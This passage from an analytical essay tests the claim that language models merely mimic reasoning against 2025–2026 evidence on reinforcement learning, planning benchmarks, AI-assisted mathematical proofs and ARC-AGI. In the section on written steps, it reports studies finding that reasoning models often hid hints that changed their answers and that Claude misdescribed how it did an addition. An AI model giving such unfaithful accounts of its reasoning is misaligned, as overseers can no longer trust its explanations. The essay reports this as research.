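If so, perhaps reinforcement learning also adds little. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that every line of reasoning in a model trained on checked answers was already present in its base model. Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of at least one success is

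pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves each 5 per cent of the time. After training, the model solves the first 80 per cent of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found crossing curves of this kind across several model families and types of problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes good solutions more frequent but narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

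A large k makes this measure hard to interpret. Answers to AIME, an American mathematics competition often used in these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that made 1,000 random guesses would have a 63 per cent chance of getting a given question right at least once. Yue and colleagues addressed this by reading some of the working and by including programming problems, which are much harder to guess. Even then, a base model gives almost any text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve almost any problem. "Already present" therefore means little without a stated number of attempts.

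Finding a solution more often also matters in practice. A person who finds the right proof once in 500 attempts, and can't tell which attempt is right, lacks the ability of someone who finds it every time.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so a problem with no correct attempt provides no successful reasoning to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries and training samples 16 attempts, there is a 98 per cent chance that none is correct. Standard training therefore helps least with the hardest problems. The paper reports that a curriculum can extend the range of problems a model learns to solve. A curriculum generally introduces problems in order of difficulty, so that success on easier ones makes success on harder ones likely enough to learn from.

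*ProRL* (2025), by researchers at NVIDIA, had earlier reported a contrary result from longer training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It then solved some kinds of problem that its base model had failed to solve even with the most attempts they allowed. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest, and on some mathematics tests the range of solvable problems still narrowed.

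Apple's results also differ between tests. Given the same total number of tokens, models with and without long reasoning solved about the same number of problems on MATH-500, an older collection that models may have seen in training. The reasoning models did better on AIME and on puzzles of medium difficulty. The comparison is imperfect because the ordinary models had also gone through post-training. But together with the longer runs, these results make it hard to defend the general claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. The claim still describes many short training runs well when the base model can sometimes solve the problems.

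### Whether the written steps produce the answer

A correct chain of thought is evidence of reasoning only if the model used it to reach its answer, and Dziri and colleagues found an early reason to doubt that models do. When a model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size it had not trained on, 82.3 per cent of its correct answers came with at least one mistake in the written steps. If the steps had determined the answers, most of those answers should have been wrong.

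Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models more directly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent. In the rest, the chain of thought gave other reasons for the answer.

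A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can also be wrong. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1, but they had found that it combined an estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit.

The written steps can still affect the answer. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out intermediate results lets it do more computation before it answers. Raju and Netrapalli cite proofs that this increases the range of functions a transformer can compute. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes in them, and checked whether the answers changed. The answers changed often on some tasks and hardly at all on others. The effect probably depends on whether the model can do the task without the steps.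 A 200-step calculation is probably too long to do without them, so a model that writes one out correctly is very likely using what it writes.

A model's reasoning text may also help it answer without meaning what it appears to mean. Kambhampati's group trained small models to find paths through mazes, using records of a search as the intermediate steps. When the group replaced these with records from unrelated mazes, the models did about as well. It is unclear whether the same applies to large models, but the result is a good reason not to judge a model's reasoning by how sensible it sounds. It makes the critics' claim that models imitate reasoning more plausible, but it also weakens their arguments that rely on foolish-looking steps, since those steps may not be how the model got its answer.

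### Plans from the newest models

If models retrieve plans by their wording, newer models should still fail when the names are disguised. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without a planning program, solved about 97 per cent of problems on average across four PlanBench sets, including Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 did much worse without such help. But PlanBench has been public since 2022, so some of these scores may reflect test problems in the training data.

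For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new problems in eight domains and used a program to check every plan. The models could not use tools. The table shows how many problems each model solved with the ordinary names and with random strings in their place.

| System | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
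| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a planning program | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Retrieval by wording describes GPT-4.1 much better than it describes Gemini 3.1 Pro. A critic could reply that Gemini retrieves by structure instead, and there is some evidence for this, because its reasoning often identified four of the domains behind the random strings, such as Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. It never identified the other four. But with random strings, Gemini solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it identified and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its success depended on recognising a familiar puzzle, its score should have fallen far more in the second group.

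The same results bear on the claim about complexity. The reasoning models Apple tested collapsed at about 30 blocks. The new Blocksworld problems have up to 477, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45, five more than the planning program Scorpion Maidu. GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for a problem about lifts. Gemini still did worse than the planner at Sokoban, and solved only about half as many problems in a task about planetary rovers. It also needed vastly more computing power than Scorpion Maidu, which runs on a single processor core. Despite these weaknesses, the results are not what one would expect if learned reasoning had hit a general barrier in 2025.

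Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, report that accuracy still collapses on nine puzzles, in tests of models that include Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. They predicted that as puzzles got harder, accuracy would fall gradually if a model was genuinely reasoning and abruptly if it was matching patterns. This test can't separate the two, because by their own formula the accuracy of a solver that makes rare mistakes also falls abruptly in the Tower of Hanoi. They define the threshold of collapse as the point where accuracy falls most steeply, so a gradual decline would have one too. Their finding that success on one family of puzzles did not carry over to others is better evidence for the critics.

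If Zhao and colleagues are right, models should fail on problems unlike their training data, but nobody outside the company that makes a commercial model can measure how much a problem differs from that data. The random strings are at least an unfamiliar format, and Gemini 3.1 Pro handled them. The claim that reinforcement learning only brings out solutions the base model could already produce is even harder to test on leading models, because testing it requires sampling the base model thousands of times, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't release the base models behind their best systems. New results in research mathematics can't settle the question either, since a base model might have produced the same proof once in a billion attempts.

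## Research mathematics as a test of the recombination claim

A proof of an open problem is a good test of most versions of the mimicry critique. If nobody has solved the problem, the solution can't be in the training data, and mathematicians can check the proof without knowing how the model found it. The exception is the version about what a base model might have produced in a billion attempts, which a proof can't show.

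The test requires a problem that is still unsolved. In 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but My AI News reports that the solutions were already in the literature. Famous problems are safer, because specialists would probably know of a solution if one existed. Even a famous problem rules out only recall of the answer. The training data may still contain every method used in the proof, so judging whether the model did more than recombine them requires tracing where each part came from.

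### Unit distances

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and an ordinary square grid about 2n. Erdős found a better way to use the grid. Away from the edges, each point has 4 neighbours at distance 1 but 16 at distance √65, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If one shrinks the grid by a factor of √65, those distances become 1, and the number of pairs rises to about 8n. The number 1,105, which is 5 × 13 × 17, gives 32 neighbours but needs a larger grid. Overall, the number of pairs grows like

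n^(1 + C/log log n),

where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal general-purpose reasoning models had found a counterexample while the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems (OpenAI, 2026). For infinitely many values of n, the model's proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

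Erdős's grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. Algebraic number fields contain richer systems of this kind. Erdős in effect kept one system and used more and more primes, while the model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger fields. If f measures the size of the field, the construction gives at most Aᶠ points and at least about Bᶠ pairs, with B greater than A. The exponent is then at least log B / log A, which doesn't depend on f. For example, if A were 100 and B were 110, this lower bound would be about 1.02.

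*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the proof's ingredients to earlier work. Golod and Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to construct infinite towers of number fields, which keep A under control as f grows. The unit distances come from an argument similar to one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. If there are many more candidates than classes, many candidates must share a class, and comparing those yields numbers of absolute value 1. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already built towers with even more of the required primes than the proof needs. The new step was to let the fields grow without limit and apply them to points in the plane.

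That step was easy to miss. Will Sawin, one of the paper's nine authors, explains that the most natural generalisation of Erdős's method gives the same bound in every fixed number field, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters. Another author, Jacob Tsimerman, had looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree and made no progress. Most people who worked on the problem probably tried to prove the conjecture, because they believed it.

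The verification is strong. OpenAI solicited the nine mathematicians' paper, but it contains a complete, simplified proof that other specialists can check. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. That version takes two older theorems as given. Sawin has also shown that δ can be 0.014, far larger than the value of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ from the simplified proof.

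*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, working without internet access, reached the same central construction in a 22-page draft. This makes it less likely that the construction was a single lucky guess, although the researchers already knew a counterexample existed when they chose the problem.

The unit-distance proof refutes the claim that models can only recite solutions. It fits the claim that they recombine known methods, but "haphazard" poorly describes an argument that specialists had missed for decades. The proof shows much less about how reliable the models are. Daniel Litt writes in the same paper that the best autonomous results have come from running models through whole lists of problems, and Melanie Matchett Wood points out that a published success doesn't show how often models wrongly claimed to have a proof.

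### How far others have checked the later claims

The table gives the position at the latest date for which reports are available, between mid-October and early December 2026.

| Claim | Announced | What is public | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Lean code, but no readable proof | Lean organisations certified the statement and the proof |
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | July | The counterexample | Terence Tao worked through it |
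| Breakdown of Navier–Stokes flow with an outside force | 8 September | Paper and Lean code | The code passes, but differs from the paper |
| Breakdown of Navier–Stokes flow without an outside force | 20 November | 79-page paper | A numerical certificate was still missing on 25 November |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | 6 October | All manuscripts | 3 withdrawn; Lean versions of 300 main results |
| Kakeya conjecture and Exponential Time Hypothesis | 26 October | The model's output | Experts had only begun to examine it |
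| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | 26 October | No proof | A committee of five physicists was deciding what to do with it |

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, has by far the strongest formal evidence. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released about 17 million lines of Lean code that he produced with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative express "full confidence" in the proof. The two groups ran several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

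The certificate covers the original hypothesis. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT also verified the generalised version for the family of Dirichlet L-functions, but not for the wider families mathematicians study. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for the original problem, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

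Alpöge described a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, but he later apologised for a joke about that figure, so it isn't reliable. The length of the code may not mean much either. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team compressed the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original.

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if a determinant built from its derivatives is a non-zero constant. A counterexample is a specific set of polynomials, which mathematicians can check by calculating the determinant and finding two inputs that give the same output. This takes far less work than checking a long proof. Alpöge credited this counterexample to Claude Fable 5. Alberto (2026) reports that Tao, a Fields medallist, thought it "highly unlikely" that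 the model had found it by brute force.

OpenAI's manuscripts are much harder to assess as a group. The Indian Express reports that a sign error in one manuscript invalidated a construction that two others used, and OpenAI withdrew all three within a day. Nobody had reviewed most of the others, so the three withdrawals don't establish an error rate for all 722. The Lean versions covered about 42 per cent of the remaining 719 main results in mid-October.

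There was even less independent evidence for the claims of 26 October. OpenAI says its model proved the Kakeya conjecture, about the space needed to rotate a needle, in every dimension. It also says the model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Outsiders can read those two arguments, but OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), the committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

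### What a Lean check guarantees

Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier results. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in another written in a different language. Reviewers must also check that the code adds no axioms, skips no steps, and states the theorem people care about. If the proof passes all these checks, the theorem is true, regardless of how a model found the proof.

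A Lean check does not guarantee that an accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with a deliberately wrong proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to translate this argument into Lean, GPT-6 Astra used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof of the statement, even though the written argument is wrong.

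They found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and OpenAI claims that a smooth flow can break down in finite time under a suitable outside force. To control m derivatives of a certain function, one lemma in the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the corresponding Lean theorem uses m + 5. A later estimate and the method of proving it also differ. This is probably because the model only had to produce code that Lean accepts, so it could replace a step with a different one.

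Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. Anders Hansen, who led the work, thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch is therefore a good reason not to treat the Lean code as a review of the paper, but it is weak evidence against the model's mathematical ability, since a second valid proof would be an achievement.

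### Known methods in new combinations

Sébastien Bubeck, who leads this work at OpenAI, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". A critic can accept the unit-distance proof and, on that basis, call it a remix of known methods, though that description would also fit much of human mathematics. Arul Shankar, another of the nine mathematicians, called the argument very "human", though extremely ingenious, and Litt compared it to well-known human proofs that settled old problems with a short, clever argument.

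Some sceptics have therefore revised their view of what language models cannot do. In The Indian Express' *When machines do math* (2026), a mathematician admits having assumed, when ChatGPT was new, that language models could retrieve information but not think originally about mathematics. The column says this assumption "has not aged well", but leaves open whether AI can reliably produce entirely new concepts. In August, Noam Brown of OpenAI likewise said that its Astra model wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures.

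The claim that models can't produce new concepts is still testable if critics specify what would count as one. One possible standard is that mathematicians not involved in the original work adopt a model's definition because it helps them solve other problems. This would take years to observe, but people judge human concepts in much the same way.

In March 2026 Tao said that proving the Riemann Hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge chose the approach for the proof himself, starting from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler setting. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he replaced a technique that doesn't work for whole numbers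 with a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

If mathematicians find only known techniques in the code, critics can still say that models recombine. But recombination would then have been enough to solve the best-known open problem in mathematics, so critics could infer little from it about what models can't do. If mathematicians find a new concept, they will have to establish whether it came from Claude or Alpöge.

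### Search with a checker

Another way to discount these results is to credit their rigour to the proof checker, Lean. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) notes that a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, but people accept only arguments that pass the check. The article gives this as a reason to trust the results, but a sceptic could infer that the model is guessing.

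Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and another of the nine mathematicians, has proposed a rough measure that shows how far guessing can go. Suppose an expert needs k bits of hints to find a proof, and a time t to complete it with those hints. The difficulty is then roughly

2ᵏ + t,

because without the hints, the expert could try every possible sequence of k bits. There are about a million sequences of 20 bits, but about 10³⁰ of 100 bits. Blind search can therefore find only proofs that need few hints. Gowers suspects that the unit-distance proof is one of these. The first hints might be to look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid and try number fields of increasing degree. Those three would probably not be enough for an expert to finish the proof, but Gowers's impression is that the full list would still be fairly short. He thinks that Guth and Katz's human solution of a related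 Erdős problem probably needed a longer one.

This gives the objection a testable limit, though estimating k is partly subjective. Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. The measure also doesn't separate models from people, since proofs that need many hints are hard for both.

The objection fits some results better than others. OpenAI says that it did not set up the unit-distance model to search through proof strategies, and the model produced the mathematics in one attempt. In its chain of thought, the model tried many ideas and dropped most of them, as mathematicians also do. Lean mattered more for the Riemann proof, which is too long for anyone to check by hand.

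If models depend on external checking, their success should not extend to work that no program can check. Understanding AI raises the possibility that a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding, because the ability doesn't generalise far beyond mathematics and programming. This is a fair prediction to test, and a result in mathematics can't refute it. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had improved a related result, so the prediction can't safely rest on failure at a particular problem.

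### Proof without understanding

In the autumn of 2026, several mathematicians and computer scientists objected that the models were producing proofs nobody understood. The computer scientist Vaishnavi Sundararajan asked in October whether a theorem "even count[s] as proven" if nobody can understand its proof. In a lecture that month, Tao argued that optimising further for problem-solving alone would harm mathematics, because failed attempts and partial progress often teach more than the solution.

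David Manderscheid, a mathematician at the University of Tennessee, made a similar argument in November in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026). He wrote that mathematicians will know that results are true but mostly not why, and that they can't apply mathematics they don't understand. James Maynard of Oxford was excited that the Riemann hypothesis had been solved but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI.

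These are serious concerns about mathematics as a human activity, but the mimicry critique is about what the model understands, and a proof that baffles its readers isn't evidence about that. People have also produced proofs that others couldn't fully check. Referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and still couldn't certify all of it. Hales then turned to formal checking, which took about 20 years of human work.

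Manderscheid makes one claim about the models themselves, which is that they could not have asked the questions that led to compressed sensing, a method that lets MRI scanners build an image from fewer measurements. Nobody can test this fairly with a current model, because papers on compressed sensing have been public for about 20 years. A testable version would be about questions that mathematicians have not yet asked.

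The objection would also be relevant to the models if they could not explain their results. Manderscheid calls their mathematical writing primitive, and Alpöge warned that his account of Claude's steps, drawn from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". But Shankar found the unit-distance proof well written, though people had helped improve the exposition. Tao also used GPT-5.6 when he worked through the Jacobian counterexample. One could test this by asking a model to explain the Riemann proof in a hundred pages, then seeing whether number theorists who have read only that explanation can apply the method to another problem.

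## The claim that models have skills but cannot learn new ones

A model that proves an open conjecture is clearly skilled at mathematics. But in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that skill alone is no evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" as much of it as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. He instead defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Applied to language models, this definition led to a new version of the mimicry critique. Critics who hold it can accept that a model has learned many procedures, not just phrases, but they deny that it can put together a new one when a task requires it.

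### Dividing skill by what went into it

If a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are intelligent, because they had to learn the game with abilities that would have let them learn other things too. A chess program may be able to do nothing else. Chollet concludes that no task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range. Leaving out the averaging over different courses of training, his formula is

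intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × D / (P + E)].

"Value" is how much we care about the task. P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system starts with. E stands for experience, the relevant new information the system receives while learning. D is the difficulty of generalising, the share of the solution that can't be derived from the system's starting state and the simplest program that fits the training examples. Chollet measures all three against the length of the shortest program that solves the task (its Kolmogorov complexity).

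Suppose the shortest solution takes 100 bits, and two systems both find it. One starts with 10 relevant bits and receives 40 more, so P + E is 0.5. The other starts with 60 and also receives 40, so P + E is 1. If D were equal, the first would score twice as high for the same skill. The second system will usually have a lower D, because less of the solution is new to it, and this reduces its score further. A system that could already do the task before training would score close to zero.

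Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure of intelligence for a real system, just as nobody can run Solomonoff's method. Chollet says his definition is not the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about it, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency at learning new skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

### A puzzle in the ARC style

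Chollet's practical substitute for the formula was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. An invented puzzle of this type might have these examples, all on a black background:

1. A red square of four cells on the left and a single blue cell on the right become a row of four red cells.
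2. A yellow pair on the left and a green line of three on the right become a row of three green cells.
3. A yellow shape of four cells and two separate blue shapes of three cells each become a row of four yellow cells.

After the first example, the rule could be to copy whatever is red, to copy the shape on the left, or to draw the most common colour. The second example rules out the first two. The third rules out the last, because the output is yellow even though the input has six blue cells and only four yellow ones. The rule must be to find the largest connected shape and lay its cells out in a row. If the new input has a red shape of five cells and three separate green pairs, the answer is five red cells, whereas a solver who counted colours would draw six green ones.

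The puzzle requires only the ability to see touching cells as an object, to count and to compare, without any language or factual knowledge. Psychologists call such basic abilities core knowledge, and Chollet limited ARC to them so that people and machines would start with similar prior knowledge. Every puzzle has a different rule, and he kept some of the puzzles private.

### What the claim rules out

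Chollet describes a language model as a store of millions of small programs. The model uses the prompt to fetch one program, or a blend of several, and runs it. He calls this "memorize, fetch, apply". More training data should therefore improve a model's performance on familiar kinds of task. But no model, however large, should score highly on unfamiliar kinds unless it adapts to each task as it works.

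This version can be tested, and for five years the results fitted it well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored zero on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored 5 per cent in 2024, while brute-force search had reached up to 50 per cent. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded in 2024 to run competitions on the test, then made the much broader claim that ARC was "easy for humans and impossible for modern AI".

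One weakness of the narrower claim is that it is unclear what counts as adapting. A model that reads three examples in a prompt is already using new information, and such examples helped GPT-4 a great deal with base-nine sums. Chollet counts this as retrieval, but he counts a long chain of thought, in which a model tries out several rules, as adaptation. The distinction is reasonable, but it is a matter of degree.

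### What o3 changed

In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 with 6 attempts at each puzzle, and 87.5 per cent with 1,024. Chollet called this a "genuine breakthrough" and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. In his view, older models stored many programs but could not recombine them into a new one, and the o-series models overcame this limitation. ARC Prize later wrote that its test had detected the moment when AI "moved beyond pure memorization".

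The result refuted the claim that ARC was impossible for modern AI. OpenAI had trained this o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training. But in his 2019 rules, Chollet assumed that solvers had seen the training puzzles, which differ from the test puzzles, so this training alone doesn't disqualify the score.

His explanation is less well supported. He suggested that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, probably with a second model to judge them, though he said that one could only speculate about how it works. He also wrote that its success "proves that architecture is everything". Reasoning models in general are language models with further training, so o3 is good evidence that language models needed to work at length before answering, but poor evidence that they needed replacing.

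The original claim survives only for models without test-time reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the launch paper for the benchmark's third edition, states that the latest such models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

### From 3 to over 90 per cent

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined more rules in each puzzle. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. Chollet had forecast that o3 might score under 30 per cent on it, even with a lot of computation. The version of o3 that OpenAI released, which differed from the one ARC Prize had tested in December, scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025.

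The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives later scores of 37.6 per cent at $2.20 a puzzle for Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent at $30 a puzzle for a system by the company Poetiq that had Gemini 3 Pro refine its answers repeatedly. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol was above 90 per cent on both editions by July 2026.

ARC Prize accepts that reasoning models have some ability to adapt, but believes these scores are inflated because developers, deliberately or not, trained the models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, little in the test would be new to it. As evidence, ARC Prize cites a chain of thought in which Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta. Those are the colours ARC uses for these numbers, but the prompt contained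 only numbers and didn't mention ARC.

That shows that Gemini's training data included ARC material, which is unsurprising because hundreds of the puzzles are public, but it doesn't show that Gemini was trained on millions of imitations. The explanation also exposes a weakness in the test, because Chollet wrote in 2019 that a good benchmark should avoid tasks for which developers can generate new data at will.

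From this, ARC Prize derived a revised claim that reasoning models can automate a domain if the base model knows enough about it and the answers can be checked exactly, whereas human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". The claim about humans is doubtful, because people also reason badly about subjects they know nothing about. But the claim about models can be tested by putting them in an unfamiliar domain.

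### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players have to work out the rules and the goal of each game by playing it. ARC Prize says "Humans can solve 100%" of the games, but the requirement was that at least two of about ten people finished each one, so a typical person would not finish them all.

The score for each completed level is

(actions by a typical successful person ÷ actions by the model)²,

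with a cap for models that beat the person. Twice as many actions earn 25 per cent and ten times as many would earn 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In practice ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human number, so every completed level earns at least 4 per cent. At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. It therefore completed at most about an eighth of the levels, by weight, and its problem was failing to solve them and not merely solving them slowly.

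GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in July. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its results on the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish but sends to companies' models for testing. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can remember between moves. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

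| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (score, approximate cost) | Provider Adapter harness (score, approximate cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,000 | 98.6%, $17,000 |
| High | 54.8%, $41,000 | 99.9%, $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,000 | 98.0%, $21,000 |
| None | 35.2%, $50,000 | 96.7%, $23,000 |

With the second harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize says it had expected that models might solve the games but would need much more exploration than people. Astra also took notes on the objects, rules and plans for each game, in a shorthand it made up as it played. This is hard to describe as fetching a stored program, unless that program is one for working out unknown games, which would be a skill for learning new skills.

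Even with no reasoning effort, Astra had plenty of opportunity to adapt, because it received feedback after every move and could use what had happened before. The bottom row is therefore not the forbidden result, although it may look like one.

### Memory between moves

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 99.9 per cent score is not comparable with Sol's 7.8 per cent, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The comparable figure is 62.7 per cent, which is still eight times Sol's score.

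ARC Prize had good reason to distrust harnesses. In its early tests, a harness that Duke University researchers had built around a few public games, with much of the strategy supplied by people, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game and left it at 0 on another. OpenAI's complaint in July was instead about the official set-up, which, The Decoder explains, discarded Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of retaining that reasoning and summarising old context, neither of which gives the model any information about the games.

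The harness with memory is the fairer test of the claim that models can't learn new skills, because a person playing the games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. The Standard harness also measures whether a model writes down the right information, which is useful for comparing companies but is a separate ability from learning new skills.

Memory may also explain part of the low launch scores. GPT-5.5 officially scored 0.43 per cent, but a table in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists 99.99 per cent for it with a provider's harness. That figure is self-reported and comes from the public games, which are easier and which ARC Prize does not count. Running the models of March 2026 on the semi-private games with their reasoning preserved would show how much of the original gap came from forgetting rather than an inability to learn.

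### What efficiency leaves out

ARC Prize paid people about $5 a puzzle on ARC-AGI-1, while o3's best score cost $4,560 a puzzle. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's score of 99.9 per cent cost about $340 a game, compared with about $13 for a person before bonuses. Intelligence as Chollet defined it in 2019 doesn't depend on these prices, though they matter to anyone who wants to use the models. His formula counts information, and he mentioned computation only as a possible addition. ARC Prize now treats cost as part of intelligence on its leaderboard, and ARC-AGI-3 counts actions.

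Actions are close to what Chollet meant by experience, at least within a game. None of these measures covers priors, which for a language model include everything it learned in training. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes, and every large language model has more. A low score is therefore strong evidence against a model, because it failed despite its advantages, but a high score doesn't show how much those advantages contributed. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games.

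A few people have tested the definition more directly. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small transformer he trained from scratch in an hour and a half on only ARC puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It might beat o3 on Chollet's formula, despite its much lower score on the puzzles, because it learned from so little data. He argues that ARC-AGI-1 remains unsolved as a test of learning from little data. Systems with little computing power are also far behind on ARC-AGI-3. The best result in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* on the hidden competition games is 16.53 per cent, using one graphics processor for nine hours without internet access.

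### Whether the new editions test the same claim

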